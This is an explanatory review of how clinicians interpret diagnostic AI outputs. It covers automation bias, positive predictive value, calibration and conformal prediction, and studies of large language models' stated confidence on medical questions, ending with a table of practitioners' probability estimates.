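# How clinicians interpret the uncertainty of diagnostic AI, and automation bias

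## Diagnostic AI and the two ways of relying on it wrongly

Diagnostic artificial intelligence (AI) is software that analyses patient information, such as an X-ray, blood results or a written history, to help a clinician make a diagnosis. In most settings the software advises and the clinician decides. This arrangement fails when the clinician follows wrong advice or rejects correct advice. Psychologists and engineers studied both failures among pilots and industrial operators well before hospitals had anything like today's software.

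Strong, Rogers and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, found 140 empirical studies from 2015 to October 2025 of clinicians working with AI, and 88 of them were about interpreting diagnostic material.

### What the software produces

Many systems put a mark on an image. Computer-aided detection (CAD) software for mammography, the X-ray examination for breast cancer, places small symbols called "prompts" over areas that might show a tumour. Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues explain in *Computer Aided Detection*, a handbook chapter, that a prompt draws the attention of the person reading the mammogram to a feature she might have overlooked. She then decides what the feature is and whether to recall the woman for further tests. Other image software suggests a category, such as a grade on BI-RADS, the scale radiologists use to record how suspicious a mammogram looks.

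A risk score is a number that applies to the whole patient. The Epic Sepsis Model, for example, estimates whether a hospital patient is developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and alerts staff when the score is high. It is part of a widely used American electronic health record system. Hundreds of US hospitals had adopted the model before anyone evaluated it independently, according to *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of how AI affects clinical reasoning.

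Large language models (LLMs), such as those behind ChatGPT, answer questions in text. A physician can type a case history into a general-purpose model such as OpenAI's GPT-4 and ask for a differential diagnosis, a list of the conditions that could explain the findings, usually with the most likely first. The model returns the list with an argument for each condition.

Some of these outputs take more work to check than others. A radiologist checks a prompt by looking at the tissue underneath it. Sánchez suggests that checking an LLM's diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making one independently, which may be why a model that is more accurate than its users does not necessarily make them more accurate. No trial has yet tested this hypothesis. A risk score is hard to check for a different reason. A doctor who receives an alert sees only one patient, and cannot tell from a single case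 how often alerts of that kind are right.

### Counting right and wrong outputs

Two proportions describe the accuracy of any yes-or-no output. Sensitivity is the share of patients with the disease whom the software flags, and specificity is the share of patients without the disease whom it does not flag. The same measures apply to people, so a mammogram reader's sensitivity is the share of patients with cancer whom she recalls for further tests.

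The Epic Sepsis Model can serve as an example. Sánchez cites an external validation across 38,455 hospital stays, which put the model's sensitivity at 33% and its specificity at 83%, and found that 12% of its alerts were correct. Together these figures imply that about 66 patients in every 1,000 had sepsis. Per 1,000 patients, the results look like this:

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
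| Alert | 22 | 159 | 181 |
| No alert | 44 | 775 | 819 |
| Total | 66 | 934 | 1,000 |

The columns give the sensitivity (22 of 66) and the specificity (775 of 934). A doctor on the ward who sees an alert needs the top row, because she wants to know how likely this patient is to have sepsis. Of the 181 patients with alerts, 22 (12%) have sepsis. Statisticians call this share the positive predictive value.

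The positive predictive value depends heavily on the base rate, the share of patients in a given setting who have the disease. Suppose a hospital runs the same software in an intensive care unit where 200 patients in 1,000 have sepsis, and suppose that its sensitivity and specificity stay the same. It will now raise 66 correct alerts and 136 false ones, so that about a third of alerts are right. On a ward where only 10 patients in 1,000 have sepsis, it will raise about 3 correct alerts and 168 false ones, and about 2% will be right. The software is identical in all three places. (In practice sensitivity and specificity may also change when the patients do, which makes matters less predictable still.)

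Someone also has to choose the decision threshold, the score at which the software raises an alert. A lower threshold would catch some of the 44 patients whom the model missed, but it would also raise false alarms for some of the 775 whom the model correctly did not flag. A higher threshold would raise fewer false alarms but miss more sick patients. The size of this trade-off depends on how well the score separates sick patients from healthy ones, but for any given model the choice depends on which error matters more. In breast screening, a missed cancer is usually the worse error, although Alberdi and colleagues note that false recalls also cause harm through needless biopsies and distress.

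The makers of early CAD software favoured sensitivity, and because cancer is rare among screened women, false prompts far outnumbered cancers. *Artificial intelligence and machine learning in cancer imaging*, a review, puts the average at between one and two false prompts per case. In a large Swedish screening trial that Sánchez describes, standard reading by two radiologists found 5 cancers per 1,000 women. At those rates, a radiologist using such software would see between 1,000 and 2,000 false prompts for every 5 cancers. Unsurprisingly, the radiologists whom Freer and Ulissey studied rejected 97.4% of the marks, as the technical review *Modern Breast Cancer Detection* reports.

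### Automation bias and under-reliance

Automation bias is the tendency to accept automated advice with too little checking. It can lead to a commission error, in which the user acts on wrong advice, as when a radiologist recalls a healthy woman because the software marked harmless tissue. It can also lead to an omission error, in which the user misses something because the system did not flag it, as when a radiologist passes a mammogram that contains a cancer because the software did not mark it. In the sepsis table, the 159 false alerts are opportunities for commission errors and the 44 missed patients are opportunities for omission errors.

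Researchers define automation bias in slightly different ways. In *Automation bias*, a study of airline cockpits, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues focus on how users think, describing people using automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". Alberdi and colleagues define it by results, as a person making more errors with the aid than she would make on the same task without it. The second definition is useful for interpreting evidence. If a radiologist misses a cancer that the software also missed, the software may have misled her, or the cancer may have been so faint that she would have missed it anyway. Only a comparison with unaided readers can distinguish these explanations.

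"Too little checking" also covers more than one kind of behaviour. In *Automation*, a report to NASA, Skitka distinguishes two routes to a commission error. A person may act on the automated advice without looking at any other evidence, or may notice that other evidence contradicts the advice but give that evidence less weight because the advice came from a machine. A reminder to check the image might help a radiologist who did not look, but it would do little for one who looked carefully, thought the tissue was benign and then deferred to the prompt.

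Under-reliance, the opposite failure, is rejecting or ignoring correct advice that would have improved the decision. Parasuraman and Riley, in a 1997 paper that set much of the vocabulary, called this "disuse" and called over-reliance "misuse". They observed that false alarms commonly lead to disuse, and that false alarms are often numerous because designers ignore the base rate when they set the threshold. In the sepsis figures, for example, a doctor who dismissed every alert would be right 159 times out of 181, but would also discard all 22 useful warnings.

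Appropriate reliance means following advice when it is right and setting it aside when it is wrong. Clinicians can apply this standard fully only in hindsight, since they would not need the advice if they already knew whether it was right. But they can aim to rely more on outputs that are more likely to be right. Becoming more sceptical of everything the software produces does not achieve this. It leads clinicians to make fewer commission errors but also to reject more good advice, and whether patients benefit depends on how often the software is right and how much harm each kind of error does.

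### From cockpits and control rooms to mammograms

Alberdi and colleagues trace the worry about relying on automation to the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who described the "ironies of automation" in industrial control in 1983. Automatic systems took over plant operators' routine work and left them to monitor the process and step in during emergencies. Those tasks are harder, and the operators now had less practice for them.

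In the 1990s Kathleen Mosier, Linda Skitka and colleagues, working with NASA's Ames Research Center, studied the problem in aviation, where flight computers had begun to calculate routes and diagnose faults as well as fly the aircraft. Alberdi and colleagues credit the group's 1998 cockpit study with introducing the phrase "automation bias", but it already appears in the full title of the group's 1996 paper, *Decision Making In A High-Tech World*. In her report to NASA, Skitka mentioned medical diagnosis and nuclear power as fields where the same change was under way.

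The more dramatic examples involve over-reliance. *Trust in automation*, Lee and See's review of the research on trust, describes the cruise ship Royal Majesty, whose navigation system malfunctioned. The crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. Researchers have also been concerned about under-reliance since the field began. The same review describes operators in paper mills who rejected automated controllers and so lost much of their benefit.

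A close parallel emerged in medicine in 1998, when the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) allowed a CAD product for screening mammograms onto the market, the first of its kind. According to *Expanding Horizons*, a review of AI in breast imaging, the product, ImageChecker M1000, scanned X-ray films and ran two algorithms on them, one to find clusters of bright specks (calcifications) and the other to find masses. By 2010, radiologists in the United States were using CAD for about 74% of mammogram readings. In *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography*, Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004) applied the aviation concept to mammography and studied how wrong prompts affect readers.

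They had good reason to expect a resemblance, because an air traffic controller watching a radar display and a radiologist reading a mammogram are both searching a complex picture for a target, and misses and false alarms have consequences in both jobs. The analogy is weaker when it comes to checking the aid. Participants in Skitka's laboratory tasks knew that their other instruments were always accurate, so they had a reliable way to catch the automated aid's errors. A radiologist who doubts a prompt can check it only against her own fallible reading of the image.

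### Why the clinician has to catch the errors

Every threshold leaves some errors for someone to catch. The engineering case for giving clinicians this job is that they and the software may fail on different patients. Alberdi and colleagues treat the reader and the CAD tool as a single system and point out that the average accuracy of each part is a poor guide to the accuracy of the whole. The pair can do better than either alone if the software catches what the reader misses and the reader overrules it where it is wrong, but the software adds nothing if it is right only in cases the reader would have got right anyway. Clinicians may also have information that the software lacks, because they can examine patients and ask them questions.

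Regulators have written the same expectation into their rules. The European Union's AI Act requires high-risk systems to have oversight measures that let people monitor them and intervene effectively, as Strong and colleagues note. For AI already regulated as a medical device, including radiology tools and diagnostic software, the deadline is now August 2028, according to *The EU AI Omnibus cuts deadlines, but not bureaucracy* in the trade publication ICT&health. One exception to human review is an autonomous system for detecting diabetic eye disease, described by Sánchez, that met its FDA test targets without a specialist rereading the images at the point of care.

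American law is more detailed about what the clinician must be able to do. Since 2016, decision-support software that meets four conditions has been exempt from regulation as a medical device. One condition is that its makers intend it to let a health professional "independently review the basis" for each recommendation, so that she does not rely primarily on the software. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), a nonbinding guidance document, explains how the agency interprets the law. Software that analyses medical images is regulated as a device whatever else it does. However, the FDA does not intend to enforce device rules on a program that offers a differential diagnosis based on symptoms, vital signs and laboratory values for a clinician to review, provided the program meets the other conditions. The same applies to a program that predicts a patient's risk of heart attack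 and similar events, unless the prediction covers the next 24 hours. For time-critical decisions in general, the agency reasons that a clinician is unlikely to have time to review the basis of a recommendation, and that automation bias increases with urgency.

All this assumes that clinicians have two abilities. One is judging how far to trust a particular output. To help with this, the FDA recommends giving them a plain description of the method and its data, the results of validation studies, and a notice when inputs for the patient are missing or unexpected. Many models also attach a confidence score, which helps only to the extent that it matches how often the model is right. But clinicians need a more detailed judgement than an overall opinion of the product. Lee and See use "resolution" for how precisely a person's trust distinguishes between levels of capability, and "specificity"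 (unrelated to the statistical term) for how far that trust attaches to particular functions or components. A radiologist might know how accurate her CAD software is on average but not know that it is worse on masses than on calcifications, or that the current image is of a type it handles badly.

The other ability is acting on that judgement under time pressure. Lee and See distinguish trust, which is an attitude, from reliance, which is a behaviour, because workload and lack of time can keep people from acting on their attitude. In their example, an operator trusts an automatic system and means to use it but has no time to engage it. The reverse could happen in a hospital, where a doctor doubts an alert but follows it anyway because she cannot spare ten minutes to investigate. She needs more time rather than better knowledge of the model, but more time would not help a colleague who cannot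 tell a good alert from a bad one.

Alberdi and colleagues doubt that either ability is simply a matter of professional discipline. They argue that some changes in how people read images once prompts are present may be inevitable, and that adapting the software's design to those changes may be easier than training people out of them.

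## What a model's confidence score means and how it is checked

A confidence score helps a clinician judge an output only if she knows what the number refers to. The same number on a screen could be the probability that the patient has the disease, the probability that the model's answer is right, or a score on a scale the manufacturer chose.

If a model gives a woman with an ovarian tumour a 5% probability of cancer and so classifies the tumour as benign, the probability that "benign" is the right answer is 95%. Engineers often mean the 95% when they write "confidence". Konuk, Welch and colleagues, for example, define it in *A framework for assessing joint human-AI systems based on uncertainty estimation* as the highest probability that the model assigns to any category. A display could therefore show either 5% or 95% for the same woman, and both numbers would be correct.

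### A mammography score of 87

Mammography software commonly scores images from 1 to 10 or from 0 to 100, according to *Optimizing Artificial Intelligence Thresholds for Mammographic Lesion Detection*. In *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, the breast radiologist Filippo Pesapane wants trainees to know that "an output of 87 is not an 87% chance of malignancy".

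The meaning of a confidence score depends on the product. Transpara, a commercial system, gives each suspicious region a score from 1 to 100. In the version that *Performance of an Artificial Intelligence Support System on Screening Mammography Cases* describes, the manufacturer labels scores of 75 and above "elevated risk", so a score of 87 falls in the top band. A separate score from 1 to 10 covers the whole examination. According to *Can we reduce the workload of mammographic screening by automatic identification*, the manufacturer sets that scale so that about a tenth of normal examinations fall into each category. The examination score is therefore a rank, and a 10 means that the examination looks more suspicious than about 90% of normal ones.

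Bergan, Larsen and colleagues (2024), in *AI performance by mammographic density in a retrospective cohort study*, counted the cancers at each of these ranks in 99,489 Norwegian screening examinations. Of the 10,406 examinations with the top score of 10, 6.7% were of women whose cancer was found at screening or within the next two years, compared with less than 0.1% of those with a score of 1. The scores ranked examinations well, but "10 out of 10" meant a chance of about 1 in 15. The Norwegian examinations also had about twice the intended share of 1s (20.5%), so even the ranks did not carry over exactly. To learn what a regional score of 87 means in a particular clinic, someone would have to collect many cases that scored about 87 there and count the cancers in the same way.

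Some products show more than one number. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI*, Subelack, Morant and colleagues (2025) used ProFound AI, which gives two scores from 0 to 100. The "case score" indicates how strongly the mammogram suggests a current cancer, relative to the images in the training database. The "risk score" is an estimated probability that the woman will be diagnosed with breast cancer within two years. The manufacturer counts a risk score of 1.6% or more as high, so a 2 would be worrying as a risk score but reassuring as a case score.

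A score given as a percentage is not necessarily a probability. In *High risk score of breast cancer by artificial intelligence (AI)*, Martiniussen, Bergan and colleagues (2026) applied two models to Norwegian mammograms. One of them, Lunit INSIGHT MMG, gives each breast a malignancy risk score from 0 to 100%. Slightly more than 10% of the mammograms in the top 5% of scores showed cancer, so those scores could be true probabilities only if they averaged little more than 10%.

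The score can also change when the same breast is imaged again. Alström, Bjerkén and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the robustness of AI lesion risk scores at different exposure settings*, X-rayed an artificial breast containing a mass that radiologists judged highly suspicious, and ran the images through Transpara. Five exposures at the same typical clinical settings produced scores between 33 and 56, a range that crosses the manufacturer's risk categories. The spread may be different in real patients, since the test used a single artificial breast, but the result is a reason to give little weight to the difference between scores of 82 and 87.

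An arbitrary score can still be useful if the clinic works out how to act on it. Mirai, a model of breast cancer risk, outputs raw scores on no standard scale, so the hospital in *Prospective deployment of AI-based risk stratification to enable expedited mammography workflow* ran it on 114,229 of its own past mammograms. The hospital flagged the top tenth of scores, where it expected to find about 60 cancers per 1,000 women.

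### Ranking patients and getting the probabilities right

A confidence score meant as a probability needs both good discrimination and good calibration, which are tested separately. Discrimination is how well the model ranks patients with the disease above patients without it. Calibration is how closely the predicted probabilities match the observed frequencies. If a model is well calibrated, about 30 of every 100 patients given a 30% probability have the disease.

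The usual measure of discrimination is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that the model gives a higher number to a randomly chosen patient with the disease than to a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, illustrate it with ADNEX, a model that estimates before surgery whether an ovarian tumour is malignant. ADNEX had an AUROC of 0.91 in 894 women, but 434 of them had cancer, 23% more than the roughly 350 that the model's probabilities implied. Dividing every ADNEX probability by 100 would leave the AUROC at 0.91, although no woman would then come near the 10% threshold that doctors often use to recommend more extensive surgery.

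A model can also be well calibrated but unable to distinguish women with cancer from those without it. One that gave each of these women a 49% probability of cancer, the share who had it, would have an AUROC of 0.5 and would not help clinicians choose whom to operate on.

Poor calibration can do more damage than slightly worse ranking. *Calibration* (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019) compares two models of ten-year cardiovascular risk, using a validation study of 2 million patients in the United Kingdom. NICE Framingham ranked patients very slightly better than QRISK2-2011, with an AUROC of 0.776 against 0.771, but it overestimated their risk. If doctors treated every man aged 35 to 74 with a predicted risk of at least 20%, QRISK2-2011 would select 110 men per 1,000 and NICE Framingham would select 206. Researchers report calibration much less often than discrimination, a pattern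 that *A Critical Methodological Review of Clinical Scores, Machine Learning* finds in models for diagnosing appendicitis in children.

Calibration is also a property of groups of patients. Suppose a model gives 100 women a 30% probability of cancer, but their findings, properly analysed, would justify 10% for 50 of them and 50% for the other 50. Thirty women would have cancer, matching the stated probability, but the 30% figure would be misleading for all 100. Van Calster and his co-authors use "strong calibration" for probabilities that are right for every combination of patient characteristics, and consider it unattainable in practice. In *Prediction models developed using artificial intelligence*, five models for diagnosing deep vein thrombosis, a blood clot usually in the leg, had similar AUROCs, from 0.81 to 0.84, but gave individual patients widely varying probabilities. Differences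 in calibration explain part of the variation.

### Measuring calibration

Researchers check calibration using patients whose true diagnosis they know. They group these patients by predicted probability and compare each group's mean prediction with the share who had the disease. A reliability diagram, or calibration plot, shows the mean prediction on the horizontal axis and the observed share on the vertical axis. Points on the diagonal mean the two match. Points below it mean the predictions were too high, and points above it mean they were too low.

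Here is an invented model tested on 1,000 patients, where "confidence" means the stated probability of disease:

| Patients | Mean confidence | Observed share with disease | Gap | Gap × share of patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| 300 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| 200 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.04 |

All three points would lie below the diagonal. The expected calibration error (ECE) condenses the diagram into one number by averaging the gaps, with each group weighted by its size:

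ECE = sum over groups of (n ÷ N) × |o − p|

Here n is the number of patients in the group, N is the total number of patients, o is the observed share, and p is the mean confidence. The last column adds up to 0.09, so the stated probabilities are off by nine percentage points on average.

That average hides the 20-point gap in the highest group, where a doctor is most likely to act on the prediction. The ECE also doesn't show whether the model's confidence was too high or too low, and it changes with how researchers group the predictions. Suppose 100 patients have a mean confidence of 0.20 and another 100 have 0.40, and 30% of each group have the disease. The ECE is 0.10, but if the two groups are merged, it falls to zero because the errors cancel. In their 2024 guidance, Van Calster and colleagues therefore treat the plot itself, with confidence intervals, as the main tool. The 2019 article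 cites a suggested minimum of 200 patients with the disease and 200 without it for a precise curve, which many small validation studies would not reach.

The Brier score takes in both calibration and discrimination. It is the average squared distance between the prediction and what happened:

Brier score = (1 ÷ N) × sum over patients of (p − y)²

For each patient, p is the stated probability, and y is 1 if the patient has the disease and 0 if not. A perfect score is 0. Suppose each patient in the table received their group's mean confidence. In the top group, a patient with the disease would add (0.90 − 1)² = 0.01 to the sum, and a patient without it would add (0.90 − 0)² = 0.81. The average over all 1,000 patients would be 0.154. Changing the three predictions to 0.06, 0.40 and 0.70 would reduce the ECE to zero but the Brier score only to 0.142, because the 120 sick and 180 healthy patients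 in the middle group would still receive the same prediction. Reducing the score much further would require better discrimination between sick and healthy patients.

Brier scores are hard to compare between hospitals because they depend on how common the disease is. A model that gives every patient the base rate scores 0.25 where half the patients have the disease and 0.09 where a tenth do, but it is no more useful at the second hospital.

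Machine-learning researchers often use the same tools to check the probability that an answer is right, comparing it with the share of correct answers instead of the share of patients with the disease. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) used this method and found that a 110-layer image-recognition network was more accurate than an older 5-layer one but much too confident. The researchers attribute this to training, which rewards a network for giving a high probability to the correct label. Once the network labels almost all its training images correctly, it can still improve its training result by raising its confidence, but this improvement does not carry over to new images.

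They recommended a simple fix called temperature scaling, which divides the network's raw outputs by a single number before converting them to probabilities. Developers choose that number using data they kept out of training. This makes an overconfident network's probabilities less extreme without changing its top answer. Not every large network is overconfident. *VOLTA* (2026) cites a 2021 comparison in which some newer designs, including Vision Transformers, were both highly accurate and well calibrated.

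### When the base rate changes

The sepsis example showed that the same software gives a higher share of correct alerts where the disease is more common. The accuracy of a model's stated probabilities also depends on how common the disease is, so probabilities that are well calibrated in one hospital can be badly wrong in another, even if the model distinguishes patients with the disease from those without it equally well in both.

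The calculation is easiest in odds, the probability of disease divided by the probability of no disease. Suppose that 20% of patients at a specialist clinic have a disease, and that a model calibrated there gives one patient a probability of 80%. Her odds are 0.20 ÷ 0.80 = 0.25 before her findings are considered and 0.80 ÷ 0.20 = 4 afterwards, so the findings multiply the odds by 16. Now suppose a patient with the same findings attends a screening programme where 2% have the disease. The starting odds are 0.02 ÷ 0.98, or about 0.020. Multiplying by 16 gives about 0.33, a probability of about 25%, but software that hasn't been corrected for the lower prevalence would still display 80%.

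The general correction follows from Bayes' rule:

corrected odds = stated odds × (new base-rate odds ÷ old base-rate odds)

In this example the factor is about 0.08, which turns a stated 95% into about 61% and a stated 50% into about 8%. Since every patient's odds shrink by the same factor, the patients' ranking and the AUROC do not change, so a hospital that checked only discrimination would not detect the problem.

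*Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts* (2023) therefore requires recalibration whenever prevalence changes. But the formula is valid only if nothing else changes, so that sick patients in the new setting resemble sick patients in the old one, and healthy patients do too. This is often doubtful. For instance, cancers in a screening programme tend to be smaller than those in women who come to a clinic with a lump.

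A 2019 article by Van Calster and colleagues describes a model for diagnosing coronary artery disease that was developed on patients of whom 31% had the disease. When other researchers tested it in Innsbruck, where 44% of patients had the disease, its probabilities were too high on average and too extreme, although the change in prevalence alone would have made them too low. Correcting for the higher prevalence would have made them worse by raising them further, but refitting the model to the Innsbruck patients improved its calibration. Hospitals need local patients with known outcomes to choose the right correction, and they need to repeat the check as their patients and equipment change.

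### Ambiguous evidence and lack of data

A model can give two patients the same probability of 50% for different reasons. For one patient, the evidence may be ambiguous because the image is blurred or two diseases look alike on it. Researchers call this aleatoric uncertainty. Training the model on more images of the same kind would not remove it, though a different test might. For the other, the model may have been trained on too few similar patients, perhaps because it learned mostly from adults and this patient is a child. This is epistemic uncertainty, and more data would reduce it.

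Fan (2025), in *Position Paper*, relates both to uncertainties that doctors already know, namely the natural variability of disease and the gaps in medical knowledge. Fan adds a separate category for patients who differ markedly from the training data, as happens under dataset shift. The distinction matters in practice because a doctor might order another scan if the image is ambiguous, but give the model's output less weight if the patient is unlike those in the training data.

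A single probability does not show whether the evidence is ambiguous or the training data did not settle how to read such a case. One way to help tell these apart is to use an ensemble, a set of models that developers train separately for the same task. If four models all give a patient a 50% probability of disease, this suggests that the evidence is ambiguous. If two give 5% and two give 95%, the average is still 50%, but the conflict between confident predictions suggests that the training data did not settle how to read the case.

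Researchers measure this with entropy, which for a yes-or-no question is 1 bit at a probability of 50% and falls to 0 at certainty. They calculate it in two ways:

entropy of the average prediction = average entropy of the members + disagreement

The left-hand side is 1 bit for both patients. When all four models give 50%, their average entropy is also 1 bit and the disagreement is zero. When they split between 5% and 95%, the average entropy is about 0.29 bits, so the disagreement is about 0.71 bits. The average entropy estimates aleatoric uncertainty, and the disagreement estimates epistemic uncertainty.

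Konuk and his co-authors warn that this division rests on strong assumptions. Models with the same training data can share a mistake and confidently agree on a wrong answer. Training and running several models also takes a lot of computation. Monte Carlo dropout is a substitute that needs less. It runs one network many times with different parts randomly switched off.

There is little evidence that the elaborate methods are much better. Konuk and colleagues compared seven approaches on ultrasound images of ovarian tumours from 20 centres. On patients from hospitals represented in the training data, the ensemble had an ECE of 0.027, against 0.047 for a standard network. On patients from two hospitals excluded from training, the figures were 0.037 and 0.039. The first test set had only 278 patients, so small differences may be due to chance. No method was clearly best for deciding which cases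 to send to a doctor, and the standard network's ordinary confidence score was competitive.

### Conformal prediction sets

Conformal prediction expresses uncertainty as a list of possible diagnoses. The developers choose how often the list should contain the right one, say 90% of the time, and use patients with known diagnoses to work out how long the lists must be.

Suppose they have 99 such patients whom they kept out of training. For each patient, they subtract the probability the model gave the true diagnosis from 1, so a larger result means the model did worse. They sort the 99 results and pick the 90th smallest, since 0.90 × (99 + 1) = 90. If that value is 0.85, the rule for new patients is to list every diagnosis with a probability of at least 0.15. For a patient with probabilities of 0.55 for melanoma, 0.30 for a harmless mole and 0.10 for a wart, the list would contain melanoma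 and mole. For a patient with 0.97 for a mole, it would contain only mole.

The method guarantees that the list will contain the true diagnosis at least 90% of the time, even if the model's probabilities are badly calibrated, but a poor model produces longer lists. The guarantee holds only if new patients and the held-out patients are exchangeable, which in practice means that they come from the same population, so dataset shift can invalidate it.

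The 90% guarantee is an average over all the patients who might be seen (and, strictly, over the held-out patients the developers might have drawn), so it may not hold for a particular kind of patient. Imagine 1,000 patients, 900 with common conditions and 100 with rare ones. If the lists include the correct diagnosis for 855 of the first group and 45 of the second, they are right for 900 patients in all and the guarantee holds. But a patient with a rare condition has only a 45% chance that her list includes it. A list with a single entry also doesn't mean that this diagnosis is 90% certain. Developers can set separate thresholds for known groups, such as children and adults, if they have enough held-out patients in each, but the guarantee is still an average within each group.

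### The confidence that language models state

The methods so far start with probabilities that a model calculates for a fixed set of answers. When a clinician asks an LLM how sure it is, the LLM instead produces a reply such as "90% confident" by generating likely next words, as it does for the rest of its text. This process doesn't guarantee that the answers it labels "90% confident" are right 90% of the time.

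Confidence can also be measured without asking the model to state it. *Just how sure are you?* (Senoglu, Toschi and colleagues, 2026) describes methods that read the probabilities the model assigned to the words of its answer, and methods that ask the same question several times and count how often the answers agree. Repeated questioning takes more computing. *Confidence Calibration for Multimodal LLMs* (2026) points out that methods that need access to a model's internals do not work on closed commercial models such as ChatGPT. Stated confidence is available from any model, so researchers have concentrated on it. They usually ask for a number. Phrases such as "probably" or "most likely" are harder to test, because someone must first decide how often answers described that way should be correct.

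*Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA* (2026) tested three families of openly available models on questions about medical images (visual question answering, or VQA). Average stated confidence exceeded accuracy for every model under every condition, and larger models were no better calibrated.

In a study by Senoglu and colleagues, MedGemma-4B, a small medical model from Google, answered 71% of the questions correctly on the easiest of three tests, 46% on the middle one and 24% on the hardest. Its expected calibration error (ECE) rose from 0.15 to 0.45 and then 0.66. If nearly all of the calibration error was overconfidence, the model's average stated confidence was between 85% and 90% on all three tests.

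*Benchmarking Off-the-Shelf Multimodal AI Models Against Dermatologists on Patient-Captured Skin Images* (Dolphin and Knowles, 2026) tested three commercial models (GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview) on photographs that patients had taken of their own skin. Each model listed up to three diagnoses per case and rated its confidence in each from 1 to 5. Dolphin and Knowles then checked, for 318 cases, whether at least one of three dermatologists had listed the same condition. Among diagnoses rated 5, 67% of Gemini's and 47% of GPT-4o-mini's matched a dermatologist's, with Claude in between.

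For a doctor deciding which cases need a closer look, it matters more that the models' ratings of their leading diagnosis barely varied from case to case. They averaged 4.1 to 4.2, with standard deviations of 0.3 to 0.5. Dolphin and Knowles also compared these ratings with the difficulty of each case, measured by how confident the dermatologists were in their own leading diagnoses. The correlations were 0.05 for GPT-4o-mini, 0.08 for Gemini and 0.18 for Claude, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. A clinic that referred patients to a dermatologist only when the model reported low confidence would miss most of the cases that dermatologists themselves found hard.

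When the researchers pooled all the listed diagnoses, higher ratings did go with more frequent agreement. But the pooled averages were only 3.0 to 3.2, so the model must have rated the second and third diagnoses on each list much lower than the first. The ratings may therefore mainly reflect which diagnosis the model prefers for a given patient, and be of little use for judging whether one patient is harder to diagnose than another.

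The test measured agreement with a dermatologist, who could be wrong, and the dermatologists often disagreed with one another. The researchers also chose to treat a 4 out of 5 as a claim of 80%, but the models may not have used the scale that way. That objection affects the finding of overconfidence more than the finding that ratings hardly varied. Dolphin and Knowles also left out the companies' most capable models because of cost and access, so the results do not show how well those models would do.

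Training can make a model's stated confidence more reliable. Senoglu and co-authors had MedGemma-4B answer each training question ten times, calculated the share of correct answers, and trained it to state a confidence close to that share. They repeated this with the image blacked out so that the model would learn to lower its confidence when it lacked the visual evidence. Averaged over the three tests, the model's expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.42 to 0.16. Its AUROC, which here measures whether right answers receive higher confidence than wrong ones, rose from 0.55 to 0.69.

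The comparison with other methods shows why a low ECE is not enough. On the easiest test, SteerConf, which combines answers to several differently worded prompts, had an ECE of 0.05, against 0.18 for the newly trained model. But it achieved this by giving almost every answer a confidence close to the model's average accuracy, and its AUROC was only 0.69, against 0.93. A doctor using it would have known roughly how often the model was right overall, but much less about which answers to doubt. On the hardest test, the new training cut MedGemma's ECE from 0.66 to 0.18, mostly by lowering its confidence in all its answers. The AUROC was 0.51, so the model was still hardly more confident when it was right than when it was wrong.

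## How clinicians combine their own judgement with a model's probability

A clinician who receives a probability from a model usually has her own opinion and has to combine the two. Doctors do something similar when they interpret a laboratory result for a patient in whom they already suspect a disease, and researchers have been testing how well they do it since the 1970s.

### Doctors' skill with test results

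In 1978 Casscells and colleagues asked 60 people in medicine how likely someone is to have a disease if she tests positive and nothing is known about her symptoms. The disease affects 1 person in 1,000, and the test has a false positive rate of 5%. If the test never misses a case, then among 1,000 people the one with the disease tests positive and so do about 50 of the healthy ones, so the chance is 1 in 51, or about 2%. Only 11 of the 60 got it right.

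*Can artificial intelligence improve medicine's uncomfortable relationship with Maths?* (Valetopoulou, Williams and Marcus, 2024) reports that most clinicians overestimated the figure. Manrai and colleagues got similar results when they repeated the question 36 years later. Their sample was 24 attending (senior) physicians, 26 house officers (doctors in training), 10 medical students and one retired physician, according to the trade publication Health Imaging. Fourteen of the 61 answered correctly.

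Both samples were small, and the question does not give the test's sensitivity. The missing figure does not justify the high answers, because a sensitivity below 100% would make the right answer even lower than 2%. *Accuracy of Practitioner Estimates of Probability of Diagnosis Before and After Testing* (Morgan, Pineles and colleagues, 2021) stated a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of 95% in its survey of 553 primary care practitioners in the United States, most of them physicians and about half of them still in residency. The median answer was 95%, the same as the test's specificity, so many respondents had probably mistaken the share of healthy people who test negative for the share of positive results that are right.

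Later work is consistent with these findings. *Illusion of knowledge in statistics among clinicians* cites studies in which clinicians who received the standard percentages gave the correct answer about 10% of the time and often confused the positive predictive value with sensitivity. Presenting the same information as counts of patients, as in the sepsis table earlier, helps, but *Risk expression using likelihood ratios and natural frequencies in Bayesian inference tasks* cites a meta-analysis in which 76% of participants (clinicians, students and laypeople together) still answered incorrectly. In *Clinical expertise and cognitive reflection predict fewer misconceptions in Bayesian diagnostic reasoning*, 30 physicians did no better than 56 students, and only 7% of all participants correctly answered a question about a coronavirus test.

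These puzzles supply the base rate, but in practice a doctor has to estimate it. Morgan and colleagues therefore also described four ordinary patients and asked for the probability of disease before a test, after a positive result and after a negative one. An expert panel worked out the right ranges from published research. The table gives the median estimates, with the panel's ranges in brackets.

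| Suspected condition and test | Before the test | After a positive result | After a negative result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia, chest X-ray | 80% (25–42%) | 95% (46–65%) | 50% (10–19%) |
| Breast cancer, mammogram | 5% (0.2–0.3%) | 50% (3–9%) | 5% (under 0.05%) |
| Reduced blood flow to the heart, exercise test | 10% (1–4.4%) | 70% (2–11%) | 5% (0.43–2.5%) |
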